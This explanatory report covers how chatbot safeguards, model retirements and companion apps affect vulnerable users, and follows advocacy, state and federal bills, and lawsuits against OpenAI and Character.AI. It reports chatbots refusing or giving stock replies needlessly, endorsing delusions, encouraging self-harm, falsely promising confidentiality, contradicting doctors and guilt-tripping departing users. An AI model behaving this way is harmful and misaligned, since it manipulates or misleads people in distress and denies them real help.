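A person who reveals a painful secret may be hurt by a stock reply. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbot users, found that users attached to a chatbot could become distressed when it didn't respond as they expected. "I just told you that my wife is cheating on me," one man wrote, "and you're asking for my name." That reply came from a clumsy chatbot rather than a safeguard, but a hotline number in place of an answer could feel much the same. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in January that ChatGPT still had a problem with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses."

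False alarms can easily outnumber real crises, and they make it more common for safeguards to hurt people. A grieving person who sets one off might conclude that even the chatbot didn't want to hear about their grief.

Companies have a good reason to accept that safeguards will offend some people who are safe, since failing to help a suicidal person is far worse. A chatbot can also respond to what the person said and give a hotline number in the same reply, as Google's panel for Gemini allows. The greater danger is probably a chatbot that gives the number and then refuses to talk. No published experiment appears to compare these two approaches in people in distress. Such an experiment would need to measure whether people contact the hotline and whether they are willing to mention suicidal thoughts the next time.

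### Changing the model in the middle of a conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a stricter model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. It had announced the plan on September 2, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, did not publicly confirm until September 27 that the system could "switch mid-chat" when a conversation turned emotional. Many users would not have read either statement, and to them it must have seemed as if a friend had turned cold just as they began to open up.

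Users described the newer models as "cold" and "robotic." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint by assessing several generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. The users may still have noticed a real difference, because a new model can show just as much empathy in each reply but lack the jokes, pet names and habits that made the old one familiar.

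In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-5.4. This is a strong safety reason to switch models, but the case for switching without telling the user is much weaker. Secrecy might stop people from learning which words to avoid, but users compare experiences online and will work out many of them. Someone who suspects a hidden switch may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, which would make a crisis harder to detect. A short message saying that a different model is now replying, and why, would avoid some of that mistrust.

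### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play shortly after Italy's data protection authority acted against the company over risks to children. Many users were "distraught," and some experienced the change as their companion's death, according to studies cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes how a sanction meant to protect children instead harmed vulnerable adults who had done nothing wrong.

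Something similar happened on a larger scale when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation, and most users lost access to it at once.

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o over the next few days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to a chatbot named Hugh. Another, who called theirs Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

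Lai also found that 52 percent of the 31 posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 percent of posts that mentioned little or no loss of choice. Grief was about equally common in both groups. The numbers are small, but they suggest that offering a choice could reduce people's anger, though not their grief.

OpenAI gave more warning the second time. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day before Valentine's Day. It explained that its newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Out of 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people, though the number would be lower if OpenAI counted only the people who used ChatGPT on a given day. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's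 popularity among people who could choose it, because free users could not.

Users protested despite the two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users spent their last days with the model trying to build copies of it. The peak in posts doesn't show that notice made people feel worse, because notice also gave them time to organize, and they knew that protest had worked before.

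Most of the posts that made a demand asked for more than the return of GPT-4o:

| What users asked for | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| An explanation from OpenAI, or for it to take responsibility | 46% |
| Continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to model switching and other changes to its behavior | 21% |
| More control over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted or delusional | 13% |
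| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, such as a copy they could run themselves | 4% |
| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a post could make several demands. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted them, and human checks of the sorting are not yet complete. Neither Wu nor Lai measured anyone's mental health, so nobody knows how many users suffered more than brief distress.

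Grief also doesn't prove that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o. People grieve when they leave a harmful relationship too, and the model had a poor record with delusional users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who saw the protest as a warning, because users may oppose the removal of a model that is good enough at winning their affection.

### What Character.AI told its users

People who rely emotionally on any service can become distressed when it goes down or closes. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' use of companion chatbots, quotes one user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. According to research that Lai discusses, when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users mourned their companion as if it had died, while others tried to recreate the same character on another service.

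In October 2026, Character.AI's users learned they might lose the service when the company sought bankruptcy protection. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it was still running the service and hoped to find a buyer, but would shut the platform down if it couldn't. It expected the sale to finish by the end of November or perhaps early December. The update explained how to export data or delete an account, and linked to a page of support resources.

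This was about seven weeks' warning of a possible closure, more than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o. But the company did not promise a minimum notice period before the chats stopped. Its post said only that it intended to warn paying subscribers before changes that affected paid features. An exported chat history would let users keep the memories and perhaps rebuild a character elsewhere, but it may be little comfort to those who think of the character as inseparable from the platform.

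### Should adults be free to choose a chatbot companion?

Many of GPT-4o's defenders thought that OpenAI had no right to decide whom they should talk to. One compared the company to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away." The underlying argument is that the law mostly lets competent adults marry badly, drink too much or spend every weekend alone. A relationship with a chatbot may look sad from outside and still be the best one available to someone who is ill or housebound. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument and says it is working toward a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults."

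The opposing argument is that consent means less when the product helped create the attachment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied users' goodbyes to companion apps and found that the apps use guilt and curiosity to keep people from leaving. Character.AI warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared," according to Neuroscience News. A user's enjoyment may also be a poor guide to whether a chatbot is good for them, since participants in the French trial enjoyed their conversations while becoming lonelier.

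Defenders of choice can reply that people are attached to many things designed to be appealing, and that human friends also plead with them to stay. That is a fair point about attachment in general, but it doesn't excuse the deletion message. A company can remove that message without taking away anyone's companion, and users' choice to stay would then be freer. The consent argument is therefore a better case for banning manipulative tactics than for banning companionship. Telling users what the trials found would also help, since adults can hardly weigh a risk they don't know about.

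Neither argument works well for someone who is manic or delusional. Such a person may insist on a chatbot they would never have chosen while well, but the company often can't tell which users are in that state. Respecting people's freedom to love a chatbot also doesn't oblige a company to run it forever. A few users proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o so that they could run it themselves. That would have given them the most freedom, but OpenAI could no longer have corrected the model or stopped it from encouraging a delusion.

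### Gentler ways to change or end a chatbot

Lai argues that companies that build companion-like chatbots take on a duty to plan how users' relationships with the chatbots will end. Lai suggests archives, optional temporary access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. OpenAI has done some of this with its warmth settings and its second retirement notice. It also withdrew GPT-4o in stages, but the people most likely to grieve did not get the extra time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, seven weeks after ordinary subscribers lost it.

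In 2025, Character.AI ended minors' chats more gradually, first limiting them to two hours a day and then stopping them. A company could also make a chatbot slightly less intimate each week, to give the user time to find companionship elsewhere. Researchers have shown that they can make a model warmer or colder in small steps. But if the company did this in secret, it would repeat the mistake of switching models without notice.

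Users could also help decide in advance how a chatbot responds to them in a crisis. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes borrowing the advance directive from community mental health care, where people write down, while they are well, how they want others to treat them in a crisis. A user might ask the chatbot to suggest calling a particular friend, and choose wording that wouldn't feel like a rejection. Because the response would follow the user's own instructions, it might feel less like being passed off with a scripted reply.

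No published trial appears to have tested any of these endings against an abrupt one. A company could test this the next time it retires a model by randomly giving some users two weeks' notice and others two months, then comparing their sleep, loneliness and contact with other people before and after. With a model as risky as GPT-4o, some users given the longer notice would spend the extra weeks in a delusional spiral. The company would have to move anyone who showed signs of one to a safer model immediately and tell them why.

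## Who is campaigning for protection, and what do they want?

The best known campaigners are parents whose children died or became seriously ill after months of talking to a chatbot. Child-safety groups, consumer groups, psychologists and lawyers campaign alongside them, as do some adults who have recovered from delusional spirals. Most want companies to test chatbots before releasing them and to pay for the harm they cause. They disagree about whether minors should use chatbots at all, and about how much the law should protect adults.

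Since 2025, lawmakers in 49 states and Washington, D.C., have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards or AI in health care, partly in response to lawsuits over children's deaths, according to Tech Policy Press' *States step in where Congress stalls on AI safeguards for kids*. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counts only bills specifically about chatbots and puts the number at nearly 100. ITIF, a think tank, agrees that children need protection but argues that many of these bills copy social media rules that don't work.

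### What the groups ask for

Consumer groups want the law to treat a chatbot as a product whose maker is legally responsible for its defects. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of nearly 250 organizations, worked with the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay to write a model bill that state legislators can copy. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) covers every chatbot and users of every age. More than 70 organizations, including a nurses' union and a farmers' union, have endorsed it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*.

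The main demands fall into five groups:

| Demand | Examples | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Design limits | Regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, and no claims to be a licensed therapist | American Psychological Association, consumer groups |
| Testing before release | Safety tests and outside certification of products for children | Bereaved and injured families, Common Sense Media |
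| Reporting | Public reports of safety failures, and monthly safety figures | Common Sense Media, consumer groups |
| Access to information | Less legal risk for outside testers, and publication of companies' own research | Common Sense Media, bereaved parents |
| Liability | A right to take the company to court | Families, consumer groups, Center for Humane Technology |

The consumer groups have also run their own tests. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) had long conversations with five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. The characters at first discouraged the test user from abruptly stopping antidepressants, but two later supported tapering off the drugs and supplied a personal plan, and one encouraged the user to follow it instead of the doctor's advice. All five said the conversations were confidential, although Character.AI's terms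 allow it to share user data with other companies. Five conversations are too few to show how often this happens.

Outside testers worry about legal trouble. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told senators that companies' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for independent safety testing (Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*). This affects more than the testers, because outside tests are the only check on the safety scores companies publish about their own models.

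Some of the model bill's provisions would do less than they appear to. It would give users a right to download their own chat logs, but it doesn't mention the parents of a user who has died. It would restrict a chatbot's use of personal data from outside its conversations, but cross-chat memory would probably remain legal because it consists mostly of what the user has typed. The bill would, however, limit the use of that memory to profile someone's personality. It would also require an hourly reminder that the chatbot is not human, which could hurt isolated users if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right.

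Adults who have recovered from delusional spirals have mostly campaigned through the courts, reporters and researchers. Allan Brooks is suing OpenAI and works for the Human Line Project, which collects reports of harm. Meetali Jain, who founded Tech Justice Law, the organization behind his suit, estimates that about 250 people have contacted it since May 2024 about harm they attribute to chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026).

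### The Senate hearing of September 2025

On September 16, 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what they believed chatbots had done to their sons. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

A Texas mother, identified in the record as Jane Doe, spoke publicly about her case for the first time. She said her son, who has autism, had been a happy, social teenager before he began using Character.AI, and that he then became paranoid, lost 20 pounds and harmed himself. She testified that the chatbot had encouraged the self-harm and told him not to ask his parents for help. The family already had screen-time limits and parental controls, and he wasn't on social media. At the time of the hearing, he was living in a residential treatment center.

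Megan Garcia, a lawyer and the mother of Sewell Setzer, said that Character.AI's chatbots had posed as romantic partners and as a licensed psychotherapist. Her own lawyers had read her son's last messages, but she had not been allowed to, because the company claimed they were trade secrets. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as Adam did. He asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o immediately. (OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT five months later, citing other reasons.)

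Torney and the American Psychological Association's Mitch Prinstein argued that these were not isolated cases. Torney said a national survey had found that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, but only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. In his group's tests of Meta AI, only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide led to appropriate help.

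Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one thing they most wanted from the companies or Congress. Doe asked for safeguards before a product goes on sale. Garcia wanted proper testing, the release of companies' research, and age verification to keep minors off chatbots. Raine wanted ChatGPT itself to change, because he didn't want it to talk to a 20-year-old that way either. Torney's answer was "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Prinstein listed frequent reminders, a ban on chatbots posing as therapists, limits on the use of children's data, and clear rules on who is liable.

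The witnesses did agree on whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked, none of them thought it should.

No company executive testified, although the chair, Josh Hawley, said he had invited Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and others. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI told NPR afterwards that they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer (*Their teenage sons died by suicide*).

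### From testimony to a bill

The demand for access to the courts is the easiest to trace from the hearing into legislation. Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. The company argued that her son, at 15, had accepted a contract that capped its liability at $100. Doe asked senators to preserve families' right to go to court.

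In his opening statement at the same hearing, before any parent spoke, Senator Dick Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm caused by their systems. He called the use of arbitration "hideous" and said companies would change if lawmakers put a price on their conduct. The idea for the bill did not come from the testimony, but the testimony gave him three families to cite when he argued for it.

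The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for changes in how companies design technology, endorsed the bill that November because it would protect users of any age. The consumer groups' model bill goes further. It would make a company liable for an injury caused by its chatbot even if the company had taken all reasonable care. An injured user would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which may be harder than proving carelessness, particularly in cases of psychosis.

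Congress has moved slowly. Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested at the hearing that chatbot measures could go into the Kids Online Safety Act, his bill to give online platforms a duty of care toward children. The bill had already passed the Senate once, 91 to 3, and then stalled in the House. A Senate committee unanimously approved it again in August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four child-safety proposals to advance that day, some of which covered chatbots. The House had passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

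In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a newer federal proposal, the SAFE KIDS Act. It would set safety, privacy and parental-control rules for chatbot companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Even a bill that many senators can support may have to compete with several similar ones.

### How companies shape the bills

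Companies have had more influence in the states, where they support some bills and ask for changes. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 on similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a new Oregon law but would have given companies protections that it did not. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have left out popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by individuals and applied the rules for children only when a company had strong evidence that a user was a minor.

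Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. It did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in the drafting. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accused lobbyists of supplying the text and using other groups to create the appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

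The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't show who wrote it, since legislators copy one another's bills and campaigners also supply text. The consumer groups include their authors' names and email addresses on the text they supply.

Hawaii's records are better evidence of what Google wanted. Google's testimony is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google supported the bill as a "responsibility floor" for the industry and requested several changes. Some of these match the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), signed in July.

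| What Google asked for in February | What the law says |
|---|---|
| Reminders every three hours instead of every hour | Every hour for known minors, unless a notice stays on screen |
| No right for individuals to sue | No right for individuals to sue |
| Coverage only of people with an account | Coverage only of people with an account or profile |
| An exemption for AI built into other products | No such exemption, but a narrow definition of "AI companion" |
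| A year to prepare | Immediate effect, with annual reports from 2028 |

Google justified these requests by saying that hourly reminders would create a patchwork of state rules, since California and New York had chosen three-hour intervals. It also said that the original definition would cover AI features in Google Maps and Google Docs, which people don't use for companionship. The second objection is reasonable, but lawmakers could exempt a tool that summarizes documents without exempting a chatbot just because it is inside a messaging app.

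The overlap also doesn't prove that Google caused the changes. Hawaii's attorney general asked legislators to delete limits on statements simulating emotional dependence or romance, warning that the limits were vague and might violate free speech. The final law omits them, although Google had praised the bill for restricting romantic and sentient personas. The law also protects a model's developer from liability when another company uses the model to build a companion. This protection helps Google, but Google's written testimony didn't ask for it. Aidgentic, a small Hawaii firm, had asked for nearly the opposite, arguing that a business building on someone else's model can't fix the model's flaws.

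The industry was also divided. NetChoice (2026), another trade group, opposed the Hawaii bill because of its privacy requirements, vague standards and penalties. In California, a computer industry association opposed the companion chatbot law but preferred it to a rival bill, according to Governing. The law's sponsor, Steve Padilla, said many of the changes he had accepted were compromises needed to pass it.

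Some campaigners would rather have no law than one like these. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that such bills would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected. Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* makes a similar complaint about Colorado and calls the GUARD Act, a federal proposal to keep minors off companion chatbots, a better model. A weak law could satisfy legislators for years or give them something to amend when the next case appears, so whether it is worse than none depends partly on what follows.

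Some companies also have closer ties to the groups that criticize them. OpenAI gives money to Common Sense Media, but the group wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until it is safe.

### Should minors be banned, or chatbots redesigned?

Garcia wants to keep minors off chatbots, while Torney wants to keep them off AI companions. They can point out that no one has shown these products to be safe for children, and argue that families shouldn't have to wait while companies experiment. The Center for Humane Technology calls age-gating a "surface-level" measure and wants companies to change the designs that create dependence. Raine has argued for both restricting minors' access and changing the designs. He told senators that the problem was "systemic," but also asked why anyone needs AI companionship for young people.

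A ban works only if companies can identify minors. Campaigners therefore object to laws that apply only when a company is nearly certain of a user's age. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition calls this requirement a "technical loophole." The Chamber of Progress also objects to such provisions, but because it argues that the wording of Hawaii's bill could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data about users. "There's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive," Bagchi said. Satisfying both sides is hard. ChatGPT's age prediction, for example, misses some minors and still asks some adults for proof of age.

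Meta has barred minors from its chatbots, as Character.AI did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. But Meta later began alerting parents about teenagers' chats with its main assistant, Meta AI, so the ban either didn't last or didn't cover that assistant.

Redesigning chatbots would protect users whose age the company gets wrong, but campaigners don't all want the same changes. Raine said that a chatbot should never discuss suicide with a minor, and noted that ChatGPT already shut down some political conversations. Refusing all discussion of suicide would have prevented many of the messages he read to the senators. It could also leave a frightened teenager with nobody to talk to, which is why the final California law has chatbots direct users in distress to helplines instead of just ending the conversation.

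### Should the rules cover only companions?

Adam Raine's parents thought ChatGPT was a study tool. The seven people whose cases the Center for Humane Technology discussed in November 2025 had also used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and several had first used it for homework, recipes or coding. A law that covers only products sold as companions could fail to protect any of them.

Hawaii defines a companion chatbot by what it does, regardless of how the company markets it. The system must be designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a personal conversation. ChatGPT remembers its users, but OpenAI could argue that the chatbot only answers emotional questions and wasn't designed to raise them, and a court might agree.

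The consumer groups avoid that argument by covering anything that simulates conversation, but an airline's booking assistant would then also have to display hourly reminders and undergo monthly risk assessments. A sensible compromise would hold every chatbot company responsible for serious injuries but require frequent testing only for systems capable of long personal conversations, which would include ChatGPT but not the airline's assistant.

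### Children first, or everyone?

Most campaigns concern children, but most of the harm reported so far in the largest published collection, 185 reports gathered by the Human Line Project, involves adults. Six of the seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 also concerned adults, and the subjects of all seven were between 17 and 48. Jain has seen harm across age groups, and says that roughly 80 percent of the people who contact her are men.

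These numbers don't show that adults are at greater risk, because adults can find a web form or a lawyer by themselves, while a child's case becomes known only if an adult notices it. But a law limited to minors would not have helped Brooks, who was 47 when his spiral began.

Campaigners have practical reasons to start with children. Durbin called child safety online one of the few issues that united the most conservative and most liberal members of his committee. Courts also give states more room to restrict what minors can see, as Hawaii's attorney general noted about sexual material. And the objection that the law should let people choose their own companions is much weaker for a 14-year-old than for an adult.

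That objection doesn't apply to every demand. Testing a chatbot before release, publishing its failures and letting injured users sue would not stop any adult from talking to it. Campaigners could seek these protections for everyone and still ask for stricter limits for children. The consumer groups' model bill, for example, would ban training chatbots on minors' messages.

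## Can lawsuits compensate people and force changes?

Some families have won settlements from Character.AI, and both Character.AI and OpenAI added protections after parents sued them. But no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot company must pay for a user's delusions or suicide. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI as of December 1, 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, so people with new claims against it will have to compete with its other creditors for its remaining money.

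### What an injured person has to prove

Most plaintiffs combine three legal claims:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | What plaintiffs allege about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous | The chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and makes them dependent |
| Failure to warn | The company knew, or should have known, of a danger that users wouldn't recognize, and gave no adequate warning | The company kept what it knew about the risks from users |
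| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would to prevent a foreseeable harm | The company released new models without enough safety testing |

California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, has two tests for a defective design. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI could point to the people ChatGPT helps, but the plaintiff would probably attack a single feature, such as sycophancy, which is much harder to defend than the whole chatbot. California courts also generally let jurors in a defective-design case hear about later improvements, so OpenAI's progress since GPT-4o could help plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible.

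All three claims also require proof that the chatbot was a substantial cause of the harm. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects each side's experts to dispute this in every case. The company will probably argue first that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that was developing anyway.

Population studies alone are unlikely to settle that argument. If chatbots multiply the rate of an illness by *R*, the share of sick users who would have stayed well without a chatbot is roughly

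$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

A civil plaintiff has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, so this share would have to exceed one half, which means *R* would have to exceed 2. If chatbots raised the rate of first psychosis by 5 percent, they would injure thousands of people, but any one patient's chance of being among them would be less than 5 percent. A plaintiff's chat logs are therefore very important because, unlike population studies, they can record what the chatbot wrote on the day a belief took hold.

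A company that worsens an existing condition is generally liable for the worsening, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that the chatbot started the illness. The medical evidence is also strongest for this effect. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had.

### How the companies defend themselves

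#### Free speech

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' messages. In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Florida hearing Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage, which left Character.AI free to try again with more evidence. She also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, overstates the decision when he tells Psychiatric Times that she ruled against the idea that the output was speech at all.

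The case settled before the judge returned to the question, and one trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. Even if chatbot output counts as speech, the First Amendment doesn't protect some kinds of speech, such as fraud, and in 2017 a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide.

#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects Facebook from liability when a user posts a lie. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies, although a company could argue that the model is only responding to the user.

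No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot that harms its user. Pierre sees two verdicts from March 2026 as a hint of how courts might rule. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who blamed Instagram and YouTube for addictive design, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed risks to children, which led to a $375 million penalty. Those verdicts show that a claim about a product's design can survive a Section 230 defense and persuade a jury. But they are weak evidence of how courts will treat chatbots, because they concern social media and because judges rather than juries usually decide questions of immunity.

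#### Breaking the terms of use

In November 2025, OpenAI relied heavily on this defense in its answer to the suit by Adam Raine's parents. It argued that Adam, who was 16, had used ChatGPT without a parent's permission, broken the rules by discussing self-harm, and gotten around safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a chatbot case. In an ordinary product case, misuse defeats a claim only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. Otherwise, it may reduce the award. For example, if a jury found $1 million in damages and put 30 percent of the blame on the user, it would award $700,000. OpenAI would have trouble calling suicidal conversations unforeseeable today, because it has estimated that more than a million people a week have them. But it published that estimate six months after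 Adam died, so his parents need other evidence of what the company knew at the time.

#### Suicide as a separate cause

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so they did not hold someone who had earlier wronged that person legally responsible for the death. Many now allow exceptions, such as when the defendant could have foreseen the suicide or had a special duty to prevent it. Judge Conway let Garcia's wrongful death claim go forward, but at that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. That history would weaken his parents' case, but would not defeat it if they can show that ChatGPT made those thoughts worse.

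OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

### What happened to the families' cases

Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Other families followed, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including hers, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Character.AI told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the settlement covered all claims in the families' suits over injuries to minors. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026. The families did not have to relive their children's deaths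 in front of a jury, but the terms are private, so other families can't use them to judge what their own claims are worth.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide before his death. Their case doesn't appear to have reached trial.

Seven suits followed in November 2025. Four concern people who died, and survivors brought the other three, including Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old cybersecurity professional from Wisconsin. Irwin's lawyer, Meetali Jain, says ChatGPT assured him that he had found a way to bend time, even though he repeatedly doubted it. He was later held against his will several times in medical and psychiatric facilities. Jain credits his survival to his mother, who kept pressing for care.

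The number of cases has grown quickly. Pierre counted at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025. A year later there were 33 against OpenAI alone, not counting suits in other courts. Most of the 33 are part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a proceeding in which one San Francisco judge handles issues the suits share, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. Each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury.

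Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October. One is by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. The lawyers say Mathias had no history of mental illness, and allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports that his father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. If the allegations are true, the case would test OpenAI's usual argument about earlier illness. A safety filter would also struggle to catch a case like this, because questions about Aristotle don't suggest that a teenager is in danger.

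The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are recovering.

### What states and federal regulators want

State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws, which generally require them to show that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly. They don't have to prove that a chatbot made any particular person ill, which is the hardest thing to prove in the private suits.

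In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" output. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, a public process for reporting incidents, and notices to users who had received harmful replies. The letter could not force the companies to act, but it makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. It accuses the company and its founders of deceptive practices and harmful interactions with minors. Kentucky also alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model without proper parental consent (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

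Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states point to replies that encouraged suicide or delusions, and to the age rating of 12 or 13 that OpenAI gave its app. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tries to make users dependent, and accuse the company of collecting children's data without consent.

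In suits like these, states usually ask for an order to stop the practice and a fine for each violation. Fines normally go to the state, so a family may get nothing even if its state wins. Nine state courts will now consider much the same claims, and they could disagree.

OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children and wants to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." In Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, OpenAI also says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning or productivity. We can learn little from those figures about the children in the lawsuits, because a hundred teenagers could average 15 minutes a day even if two of them spent ten hours a day.

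The states have reason to think this approach can work. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta settled after a trial and two jury verdicts, and OpenAI hasn't yet faced either.

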